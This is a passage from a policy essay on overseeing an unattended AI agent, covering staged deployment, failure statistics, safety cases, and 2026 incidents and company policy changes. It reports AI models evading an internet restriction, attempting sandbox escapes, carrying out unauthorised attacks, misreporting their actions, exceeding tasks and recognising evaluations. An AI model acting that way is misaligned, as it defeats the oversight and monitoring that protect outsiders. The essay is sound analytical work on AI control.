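The 2026 agreements suggest which terms the overseer in the agent case should fix and which it can leave to negotiation. Developers and assessors can sensibly settle the number of people, the laptops they use and the methods they try, because these depend on the system. The terms that developers narrowed most often concerned who chooses the evidence and who controls the report. An assessor has little bargaining power over either, so the overseer should settle both in advance. A tenth step might read:

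10. Outside assessment. An assessor chosen by the overseer may decide which logs to read and which staff to interview in private. The developer gives written reasons for any refusal. The assessor tells the overseer of a serious fault within 72 hours and gives it every report without redactions. The assessor publishes its conclusions without needing the developer's approval, and states whether anything removed was important to them.

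This step meets most of the criteria for a minimum requirement. It is useful however much outsiders' interests turn out to matter, and an inspector can check it by counting refusals and comparing dates. Part of it cannot be supplied later, because staff leave and forget. The cost per run depends on the developer's size. If two full-time assessors cost $600,000 a year (an illustrative figure), a developer with 52,000 runs a year pays about $12 a run. A start-up with 20 runs a week would pay about $580 a run, so the overseer should let small developers share an assessor who visits them in turn.

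A model may recognise the trap website, but an assessor inside the company can also run a test that avoids this problem. With access to the monitoring system, the assessor can insert a harmless imitation of a break-in among the week's real records and check whether the log search flags it within seven days. The agent's behaviour does not affect the result, and if the search misses the imitation, the overseer learns of the fault before it harms an outsider.

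## Deploying in stages and judging what safe operation proves

The overseer of the unattended agent now has a written minimum and an assessor inside the company. It still has to decide how many runs the developer may start with, and what the results must look like before that number grows. Staged deployment means widening use step by step, with each step conditional on what the last one showed. For the agent, the stages might look like this (all figures are illustrative):

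| Stage | Runs | Users | What the agent may reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | The developer's staff | Saved copies of public web pages |
| 2 | 2,000 | Twenty customers | Live sites whose owners have agreed |
| 3 | 4,000 | Several hundred customers | Other sites, except payment systems and emergency services |
| 4 | 1,000 a week | Anyone who pays | The same as in stage 3 |

A failure in stage 1 should affect only the developer. In stage 2, it can affect website owners who agreed to take part and know whom to call. People who have not agreed to take part are exposed only in stage 3, after the developer has had 3,000 runs to find faults. Stage 1 uses saved pages because even a research task can go wrong on the live internet, as one did in a case involving Australia's Medicare agency.

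OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar sequence. A model first runs on isolated research computers, then OpenAI's employees use it for practical work, and then customers get access. It needs a safety review before each move. During training it has no live internet access, because the company can't yet rely on the model's good behaviour to prevent harm.

### Advancing, holding and the burden of proof

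At the end of a stage the overseer can let the developer advance, hold it where it is, or stop the runs. Write P for the chance that the next stage causes a serious harm, L for the loss if it does, and B for the benefit that people lose if the stage waits. The expected loss is P × L, so the overseer should hold if

P > B / L

Suppose that delaying stage 3 would cost users and the developer $5 million. If a serious harm would cost $10 million, the overseer should delay when the chance of that harm is above 50%. If it would cost $1 billion, the threshold falls to 0.5%. Nobody knows how much a serious harm would cost outsiders, so it makes sense to do the calculation with both a low and a high estimate.

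B is the cost of the delay, which is usually much smaller than the value of the product, since most customers who would have bought in March will still buy in May. The developer will supply this figure and has an incentive to make it large. The formula also offsets losses to outsiders with gains to customers. A 50% chance of causing $10 million in damage to people who get nothing from the agent is hard to defend unless somebody compensates them, so the overseer may want a stricter limit for harm to outsiders.

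Often the evidence won't show whether P is above the limit. The deployment should then stay at its current stage by default, including while an appeal body considers the case. Existing users keep their current access, and the developer can resume the expansion later, whereas some harms from expanding are permanent. This default puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is reasonable because the developer has the logs and the engineers, and profits if the expansion is approved.

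OpenAI accepted a version of this burden before the incidents of 2026. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field to have safeguards that OpenAI itself judges sufficient before deployment. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

Where developers don't need permission, the burden falls on whoever wants them to stop. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general had to ask a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until outsiders had approved its safeguards. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Zvi (who blogs as thezvi), discusses the request and quotes security researcher Sean Heelan on the wider disagreement. Heelan thought OpenAI assumed that training had to go ahead and that the company would try to minimise incidents. He instead expected training to be allowed only if the company could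 guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems.

No developer can give an absolute guarantee, so Heelan's rule, read strictly, would end this kind of training. Zvi would tolerate some interference if OpenAI could easily afford to pay for the damage and did so, but he doesn't extend that tolerance to unbounded damage. His view fits the formula, in which the permitted chance of harm falls towards zero as L grows.

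### What stops a stage

Under the draft minimum, a named person on duty can stop every run. That person needs criteria for when to do so, set before the stage starts, when nobody is under pressure to keep the runs going. Serious harm to an outsider should stop the stage. So should a failure of the logs or the monitoring, because later runs could then have problems that nobody notices.

Staff also need a default response to ambiguous alerts. In August 2026, OpenAI expected staff to pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring increased the computing used by the monitored activity by an estimated 20%.

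An incident a month later showed how hard such a rule is to follow. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a restriction meant to keep it offline and queried a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule covered this run, staff missed the limit by about two hours. An automatic pause that a person can lift would not depend on how quickly staff decide, though it would interrupt more harmless runs.

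For minor events, such as a form sent to the wrong office, the overseer can set a weekly count that triggers a pause. Suppose it expects one such event per 1,000 runs, and there are 1,000 runs a week. Chance alone would produce four or more events in a week about once a year, so four is a sensible threshold. If the real rate is five times as high as expected, about three weeks in four will reach that threshold.

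Developers should treat an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it, as Zvi recommends, partly because attempts are frequent enough to measure. Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. At that rate, an agent that ran 1,000 times a week would make about 15 attempts. An increase to 40 would be obvious within days, even if every attempt failed.

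### The rule of three

Suppose that stages 1 and 2 go perfectly and the developer has 3,000 runs with no serious harm. If each run fails with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is so high that this chance is below 5%, the clean record would have been a surprising piece of luck, and statisticians treat such values as ruled out with 95% confidence. The limit is where

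(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For 3,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%, or one failure in 1,000 runs. At that rate, the chance of completing all 4,000 runs in stage 3 without a failure is 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%. The clean record is therefore compatible with about a 98% chance of at least one serious failure in stage 3.

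The true failure rate could be anywhere between zero and the upper limit, so the 98% isn't a forecast. If an overseer assumes that every failure rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before the first run, the forecast chance of a failure in stage 3 is about 57%. That assumption is arbitrary, but even this lower figure is above the 50% limit for a $10 million loss.

The same arithmetic shows how many clean runs the developer would need before stage 3:

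| Loss from a serious harm | Hold if its chance in the stage exceeds | Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at 1,000 runs a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 1 in 5,800 | About 17,000 | 4 months |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 1 in 800,000 | About 2.4 million | 46 years |

The developer replaces its model every three months, after about 13,000 runs, so no single version could collect even the smaller number.

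Making stage 3 smaller does not solve the problem. A stage of 300 runs has at most a 26% chance of a failure at the 0.1% rate. But delaying 300 runs costs only $375,000 if the benefit is the same for each run, so the limit on the chance of a $10 million loss drops from 50% to 3.75%. Smaller stages still help because they give the overseer more chances to stop the deployment.

Reducing the loss helps much more. If the overseer can keep the agent away from any system whose failure would cost $1 billion, so that the worst plausible loss is $10 million, the developer needs 17,000 clean runs instead of 2.4 million. Before the first run, no evidence rules out a failure rate of 100%, so a strict overseer could let the developer begin only if it would accept the worst loss in stage 1 even if that loss were certain, which is why stage 1 uses saved web pages.

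### Why an agent's clean runs prove less

The rule of three assumes independent runs. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 100 kinds of task, each repeated 30 times with small changes. If the repeats always succeed or fail together, the overseer has only 100 independent results, and the upper limit is 3% instead of 0.1%. Agents can also influence one another, as in the attack on Hugging Face, where hundreds of them coordinated, so runs by 30 agents that share a message board shouldn't be counted as 30 independent results.

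*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent. In one of its examples, the confidence that the assessor can safely claim eventually falls as the run of tests without a failure gets longer, because the tests start to look like repeats of each other. This does not happen if the system could be entirely free of faults. The paper's example is a nuclear reactor's protection system, which is simple enough for an assessor to be 70% confident that it has no faults, a claim nobody could honestly make about a large AI model.

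A change of model is a more obvious problem, since strictly speaking the new version has a record of zero runs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites methods for reusing evidence gathered before a self-driving car's software changed, one of which assumes that the change was an improvement. AI developers can't assume this. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI found in September that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within its limits. An overseer who had added the predecessor's clean runs to the new model's record would have been too confident.

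Changing what the agent is allowed to access has a similar effect. The 2,000 runs in stage 2 took place on sites whose owners had agreed to take part and had probably tidied them up beforehand, so the runs provide little evidence about how the agent would behave on a neglected government server.

A developer may want to use tests to reach the number of cases it needs, since tests are quick and harm nobody, but they are weaker evidence if the model recognises them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an experiment by Apollo Research on GPT-5.5. Apollo tested whether the model would do badly on purpose when led to believe that high scores might cause its developer to block its release or make it unlearn skills. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples, and none of the comparison samples, its written reasoning showed at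 least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment.

If an assessor discarded 52% of 3,000 test runs for this reason, 1,440 would remain, and the upper limit would double to about 0.2%. Even that may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models that believe no one is watching or controlling them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to show that test results apply outside the test. But he thought there was strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

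Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, while the AEF-1 standard suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A single run of the agent in the invented case takes almost four days.

A clean record is evidence of safety only if someone would have noticed a failure. OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the Medicare intrusion, and until then the run would have counted as a success. Each stage should therefore end with a pause long enough to search the logs and receive complaints from outsiders.

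### Adding what was known before the first run

An engineer might object that the rule of three ignores what the developer knew in advance. Airlines already know something about a new aircraft from drawings, calculations and tests of its parts. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, three researchers in software reliability, worked out how to combine such knowledge with a record of safe use. They were writing about self-driving cars, which would need an impractical amount of accident-free driving to prove they are safe enough.

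*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* summarises a method called "confidence bootstrapping". The developer starts with limited use, and the assessor calculates a cautious lower bound on the chance of operating without failure over a limited future period (the "confidence horizon"). Safe operation then raises the bound, which permits wider use.

In a simple version of this approach, the assessor first states a probability θ that the system has no fault capable of causing the harm. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, covers the case where there is such a fault, with an unknown failure rate p. After n clean runs, the chance of a failure in the next m runs is

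(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)ⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − p)ⁿ]

The assessor doesn't know p, so they use the value that makes the result largest. That value is somewhere between very high and very low, because a failure would almost certainly have happened already if p were very high, and would probably not happen in the next m runs if p were very low.

After the agent's 3,000 clean runs, the worst-case chance of a failure would be:

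| Initial confidence that no such fault exists | Next 300 runs | Next 4,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4% | 3% |
| 50% | 3% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% | 58% |
| Rule of three, for comparison | 26% | 98% |

The result depends heavily on the assessor's initial confidence. At 90% confidence, stage 3 could go ahead if the possible loss were $10 million, but not if it were $1 billion. The result also depends on how large the next stage is compared with the record so far, which supports the common-sense practice of expanding slowly at first.

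The calculation assumes that the initial confidence comes from evidence other than the runs themselves, such as an analysis of the design. It also assumes that the system and its conditions of use stay the same, that the runs are independent for any given failure rate, and that someone notices every failure. A self-driving car with fixed software on a familiar route comes reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, but the unattended agent does not, because it gets a new model every three months and has the whole internet to work on.

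The initial confidence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. An engineer can read all the code of a simple device and look for faults, but nobody can do the same for an AI model. A developer asked to name a figure may well say 90% because that is the figure it needs. The method is more useful for the software around the model. A program that allows connections to 500 approved sites and blocks everything else might be simple enough for an inspector to justify a level of confidence that it works. The overseer should still be cautious, because the agent that queried a chatbot in September had found a gap in this kind of restriction.

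### The Boeing 787 battery

Aviation regulators have long experience approving aircraft before they have flown much, but they still misjudged the lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787. Existing rules did not cover such batteries properly, so in 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued Special Conditions 25-359-SC, which set nine requirements. One was that the design must prevent temperature or pressure from rising out of control. To show compliance, Boeing assessed what could fail and how often, and predicted that a battery cell would vent, or release its contents, about once in 10 million flight hours.

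On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later another battery failed during a flight in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. Cells had vented in both cases. The whole fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014).

Two events in 52,000 hours is one per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate. If Boeing's prediction had been correct, the chance of seeing two or more events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000. Two events were too few to measure the true rate well, but they were enough to show that the prediction was wrong.

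Flight experience could not have supported the prediction, because by the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above one in 10 million hours takes 30 million hours without a failure. Boeing had to rely on tests and analysis, and these missed what happened at Boston, where a short circuit in one battery cell led to overheating that spread to the other seven. AIN's *U.S. Authorities Find 787's Certification Assumptions Unsound* (2013) reports that Boeing's certification tests had found no evidence of such spreading.

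The NTSB found two faults in the testing that AI developers could easily repeat. The battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had not tested it under the most severe conditions possible in service, and the battery it tested differed from the final design. Boeing's analysis also left out the possibility that a short circuit inside one cell could set off the others. The NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire* attributes the incident to Boeing's failure to design for the worst effects of a short circuit. A developer that tests an agent for an hour and sells it for three-day runs, or adjusts the model after the last test, makes similar mistakes.

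The FAA then grounded the American fleet. In April 2013 it ordered airlines to install a modified battery before flying the planes again. The battery now sits in a steel enclosure, with a duct that carries smoke out of the aircraft. Boeing also changed the battery itself to limit the worst effects of a short circuit. The enclosure and duct limit the damage a failure can do, so they are useful even if the new estimate of the failure rate is also wrong.

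### Stages, pauses and a withdrawal in 2026

AI companies made several decisions about staged deployment in 2026, not all in response to the same danger. In the spring, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. When OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September, it limited the model's full hacking functions to a small group of testers. It had rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity because, with suitable tools, the model could find unknown weaknesses in secure systems and work out how to attack them without human help.

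Choosing customers carefully protects the public from people who would misuse a model, but it offers less protection from a model that exceeds its instructions while working for an honest customer. Mint reports that in simulations by the UK government's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks. Restricted access would help with such failures only if the selected customers watched the model closely and reported what they saw.

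OpenAI's handling of its long-running internal model is a better example of staging for that purpose. OpenAI paused the model after finding failures that its tests had missed. Before restoring access, it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. This was a sensible test of the repair, but it covered only failures that OpenAI had already seen, and the model does not always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay. The evidence justified limited access but would not have justified a general release.

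After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI made pausing the default for its research. In August it paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run for longer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes these delays to the attack and to early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level. Work on Astra could resume only where the computing environment met a stricter security standard. Help Net Security reports that a significant number of tasks were still waiting in mid-August and that the research delays were costly.

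A second pause followed the September chatbot incident. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, with no internet access during training. OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were ready, but an overseer would have wanted outsiders to test them first.

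OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October but announced on 28 September that it would not. In tests, the model did not always accurately tell users what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

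The decision counts in OpenAI's favour because the company acted on bad results before anyone outside it was harmed. It was also a fairly easy decision. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers lost little by waiting, and OpenAI could reuse the underlying model for later versions. In the formula, B was small and the evidence about P was clear. The decision would be harder if the results were ambiguous and the company needed the model to catch up with a competitor.

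David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that the company's whole approach of "iterative deployment" is wrong. Under this approach, OpenAI releases systems, finds the problems and improves the safeguards. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the time for trial and error is over as models become more capable. He wants AI laboratories to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a catastrophe.

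OpenAI can cite its long-running model and reply that a company that refused to learn from use would know less. Each argument is right about a different kind of loss. Trial and error is a good way to learn about failures that people can tolerate and repair but a terrible way to learn about others, and the first large stage of a deployment may include both kinds. The 787 was part of the kind of system that Robinson admires, and it still had a battery fire. The extra layers he wants would keep such a failure small.

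### What a safety case adds

An overseer who can't wait 46 years for clean runs can instead judge a stage using a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and stress that operators keep the document up to date for as long as the system is in use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that AI developers use safety cases to explain decisions about development and deployment.

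A safety case for stage 3 of the agent might claim that no single failure will cost outsiders more than $10 million. The developer could support this with three narrower claims:

- The agent cannot reach payment systems or emergency services, as tests of the network filter show.
- If it breaks into anything else, the monitoring notices and someone stops it within an hour, as trials with imitation break-ins show.
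- An agent can't do more than $10 million of damage in an hour, because of the limit on how many runs are in progress at once.

The argument limits L without needing 2.4 million clean runs, and it helps the overseer see which claims need closer checking. OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop its run in September, so an overseer who knew of that delay would ask for better evidence on the second claim. If that evidence fails, the overseer can hold the deployment at its current stage until the developer repairs that part of the case.

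A safety case should explain what its test results imply, rather than list them and leave the reader to work that out. Anthropic, which published outlines of possible safety cases in 2024, suggested that the conclusion should ideally be an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It thought a mathematical guarantee was probably out of reach and that a complete case could run to hundreds of pages.

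On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for making such a case before it trains a model. They cover the training data, the sandboxes, the monitoring and the required approvals from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Before a run, staff should imagine that it has gone wrong and write down their objections. Agents' records should be stored where nobody can alter them, and developers should set limits on how often a model may recognise tests before training has to stop.

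The company called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release to customers, so they would not have applied to the unattended agent once it was at work. In November OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases, but it did not make clear how far they extend to deployment.

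The main weakness of a safety case, like that of a hazard plan, is that a reviewer can find nothing wrong with the argument and still miss a danger that its authors never thought of. Boeing's analysis of the 787 had this weakness. Zvi has the same worry about OpenAI's guidelines, which ask developers to list the remaining risks, and he doubts that following every guideline would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. The developer also writes the safety case and wants it to succeed, so it has little reason to look for objections that would refute it. Outside assessors can test some of the case's claims, as OpenAI expects its embedded evaluators to do.

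The overseer can reduce the problem by asking someone else to attack the case before approving it. For example, it could give a team a copy of the agent and a week to cause $11 million of damage in a simulation by a route the document doesn't mention. If the team succeeds, the overseer should delay stage 3. If the team fails, the overseer has learned only that one team couldn't find such a route in a week. The overseer should therefore still begin stage 3 with few enough runs that the person on duty can stop them all.

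## Revising the procedure as experience arrives

In stage 3 of the unattended agent, the overseer will probably find that parts of its procedure are wrong. The log search may flag 400 harmless events for every real one, or website owners may complain about something nobody thought to list. Such mistakes can go unfixed for a long time. New York's welfare hearings, for example, hardly changed in four decades. Anthropic and OpenAI changed their safety rules quickly in 2026, but outsiders couldn't always tell whether the companies had learned something or were trying to keep up with each other. The overseer can decide in advance what will force a review, which changes will happen automatically and who must approve the rest.

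### Tools for revision

An expiry date ends a rule or a permission unless someone renews it. Expiry suits emergency orders, and it suits permissions that the overseer granted on thin evidence, because the developer has to come back with its records to renew them. It doesn't suit minimum requirements such as keeping logs. The overseer would have to defend those again at every renewal, and the developer could escape them by dragging out the talks.

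A review trigger obliges the overseer to reconsider the procedure but leaves the outcome open. For the agent, the triggers might be (with illustrative settings):

| Trigger | Setting | Suits | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Every six months | Slow changes, such as cheaper monitoring | The developer may replace its model twice between reviews |
| Incident | Any serious harm to an outsider | Failures that nobody listed | It comes after the harm, and only if someone notices |
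| Number of runs | Each time the total doubles | Estimates of how often runs fail | Many easy runs can look like experience |
| New capability | The agent can do something that the developer's written reasons ruled out | Dangers that past runs can't reveal | People may disagree about whether it has happened |

Reviewing the procedure each time the total number of runs doubles is sensible because, by the rule of three, doubling the number of runs without a failure halves the upper bound on the failure rate. This schedule also adjusts to growth in use. If the agent reached 10,000 runs a week, a review every six months would come only after another 260,000 runs.

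Some changes shouldn't wait for a review, so the overseer can write a rule that tightens limits automatically and loosens them only on evidence. Suppose any serious harm to an outsider halves the number of runs allowed at once, which cuts the agent from 1,000 runs a week to about 500. The developer gets the old limit back after 3,000 clean runs, which take six weeks and are enough to rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000. If a false alarm triggers the rule once a year, the developer loses 3,000 of its 52,000 annual runs, or about 6%. The developer can plan for that loss, but nobody can set an upper limit on the damage from letting a faulty agent continue at full speed.

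Oversight procedures can accumulate useless steps when they tighten automatically but take work to loosen. The overseer can find these steps by checking what each step caught in the past six months and whether another step caught the same events.

Recording the reasons for each requirement makes the procedure easier to revise. The overseer writes down the harm it wants to prevent, the evidence it has and the finding that would change its mind. For example, it might require testing the stop control every shift because the control failed once in 200 trials. If the next 2,000 tests all pass, which would take nearly two years, whoever holds the job by then can see that the reason has weakened.

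### Recombinant DNA

The American rules on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) began strict and loosened in steps. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. One fear was that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. Nobody had seen this happen or could say how likely it was. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to propose conditions for resuming the work, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines the next year.

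| Date | What the NIH required | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| June 1976 | Four levels of laboratory containment, weakened bacteria for riskier work, a ban on some experiments | Expert judgment about dangers that nobody had observed |
| December 1978 | Less containment for many experiments, exemptions for others, a way to lift bans case by case | Expert meetings on gut bacteria and viruses, and no known illness |
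| January 1980 | The lowest containment for most work with the standard laboratory bacterium | Experiments on mice, and more experience |
| April 1982 | Approval in place of the remaining bans, but still compulsory rules for institutions with NIH money | Further years without known harm |

At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard bacterium, the strain *E. coli* K-12, survives poorly in the human gut and that researchers were very unlikely to make it cause an epidemic by adding DNA. NIH scientists then tested a case close to the original fear. Under the strictest containment, they put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into the bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. This caused almost no infections.

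The NIH also revised how it made such decisions. From 1978, it had to give public notice of a major change, allow time for comment and seek advice from a committee that included people from outside biology. Its director then had to find that the change posed no significant risk to health or the environment.

Scientists and companies stood to gain from looser rules. Genetic engineering firms were forming, and American researchers feared falling behind laboratories abroad. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that these interests influenced which questions the experts asked. The Falmouth conclusion, for instance, concerned epidemics and gave less attention to the people who handled the bacteria.

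The NIH relaxed its rules first for K-12, the organism it had studied most, which suggests that evidence still mattered a great deal. It also published much of the correspondence and comment, so outsiders could check its reasoning. Decades of work without a known epidemic support the decision to loosen the rules, but they can't show how much of the early caution was necessary.

### Commercial spaceflight

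Since December 2004, Congress has barred the FAA from making most rules for the safety of people who fly on private spacecraft, so that companies could gain experience first. The FAA still protects people on the ground. Operators must warn passengers in writing that the government has not certified the craft as safe.

The ban on rules was due to last eight years. Congress extended it to October 2015, then to October 2023 and, after some short extensions, to January 2028, when it will have lasted 23 years.

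Experience with suborbital passenger flight has come slowly. In October 2014, Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke apart on a test flight, killing the co-pilot and injuring the pilot. The NTSB found that the co-pilot had unlocked the movable tail too early and that the builder, Scaled Composites, had not guarded against this single mistake. Passenger flights began in earnest only in 2021. Virgin Galactic reached space 12 times between 2018 and 2024, and Blue Origin's New Shepard had carried people 16 times by the end of 2025, all without a death. A New Shepard booster failed in September 2022, but nobody was aboard and the capsule escaped as designed.

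By the rule of three, 28 flights without a death rule out only fatal accident rates above about 10% per flight, and even that estimate combines two very different craft. Industry representatives conclude that regulators don't know enough yet and that early rules would freeze designs that are still changing. They prefer standards that companies write together. A 2023 report from RAND, a research institute, instead recommended letting the ban expire. Expiry would not itself create any rules, but it would let the FAA begin the years of work needed to write them while flights were still few.

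Both readings fit the record because Congress never made the end of the ban depend on evidence. In 2015 it asked for measures of whether the industry was ready for a safety framework, but it still set the ban to end on a fixed date. As that date approached, companies had an obvious interest in another extension, and there was no agreed number of flights or accidents that would count against them. The law does include an incident trigger, which lets the FAA restrict a design or practice, but only after it has caused a death, a serious injury or a near miss.

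The NIH put the burden of proof on people who wanted looser rules, while Congress put it on people who wanted any rules at all. The main defence of Congress's choice is that passengers consent to the risk by signing a form and can choose to stay at home. The owners of the websites that the unattended agent visits have not consented, so the overseer has a stronger reason to follow the NIH's approach.

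### Karnofsky's case for early release

AI companies began writing their own safety policies in 2023, well before most governments had rules. Many of these policies were "if-then commitments", in which a company promises certain safeguards if its models reach a certain capability. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defended publishing such policies while they were still rough.

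Karnofsky argued that waiting for mature risk management would take too long, since other industries needed decades to develop it. For AI, people can't yet answer basic questions, such as which steps in making a biological weapon a model could help with and how much it would help each kind of attacker. Solid answers may arrive only after dangerous models exist. He therefore wanted companies to treat a safety policy like an early version of a product, which they release, find fault with and improve. He suggested that critics worry less about rigour and ask how often a company revises its policy, and whether it lists its open questions and eventually resolves them.

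Karnofsky was not a neutral judge of company policies, because he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company soon after comparing such policies to products. The comparison also fails for outsiders, who are not customers and so cannot switch to another company when a safety policy is bad.

Events since 2024 partly support the case for rough policies, which have given outsiders something definite to check. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR could criticise that conclusion only because there was a published threshold. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. By autumn, METR was working from internal test scores, which are better evidence.

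But under Karnofsky's first measure, the frequency of revision, a company gets as much credit for weakening a promise as for strengthening one. This became a practical problem in February 2026.

### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company will adopt as its models become more capable. In the original 2023 version, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures couldn't keep up. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and would now consider a delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

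Anthropic explained that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. None of these reasons was that the models had become safer. The last is openly about competition, but it may still be correct, because a pause by one company would do little good if its rivals released the same capabilities a month later with weaker safeguards.

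In return, Anthropic promised to publish roadmaps and regular risk reports, which have been useful to outsiders. But outsiders can't easily check the new condition for a delay, because Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant. They can at least see that the company removed its most demanding promise as its models approached the point where the promise might apply.

Later that year Anthropic slowed down anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that risk prevention needed time to catch up. On 30 November he announced that the company had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, from November to January. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security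 issues in its internal systems, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors.

Amodei recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every developer. Anthropic chose a wait of only 14 days for itself, and the pace at which it trains internal models suggests why. According to The Indian Express, three of them finished training in July, August–September and September–October, or roughly one every six weeks. At that pace, a 14-day wait takes up about a third of the time between models, while under a 60-day wait each model would have a successor before anyone could use it for research. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October share prospectus as a claim that it would lose to its rivals without AI-driven research. Competition therefore seems to explain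 the length of Anthropic's wait, though not its decision to have one.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full stop because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and because he thinks careful developers can build it safely. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how outsiders could know that even the delay was real. Nobody outside had seen the November date, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The prospectus had also disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors on 26 October, so the announcement was only partly new. Tech Trenches accepts that something in the schedule moved, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. An embedded evaluator with access to the training schedule could settle whether the delay was real by confirming the planned and actual dates.

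### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI mostly tightened its rules after July 2026, and the immediate cause was the Hugging Face breach. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. It also had its strongest models try to break out of the environment where it trains new ones.

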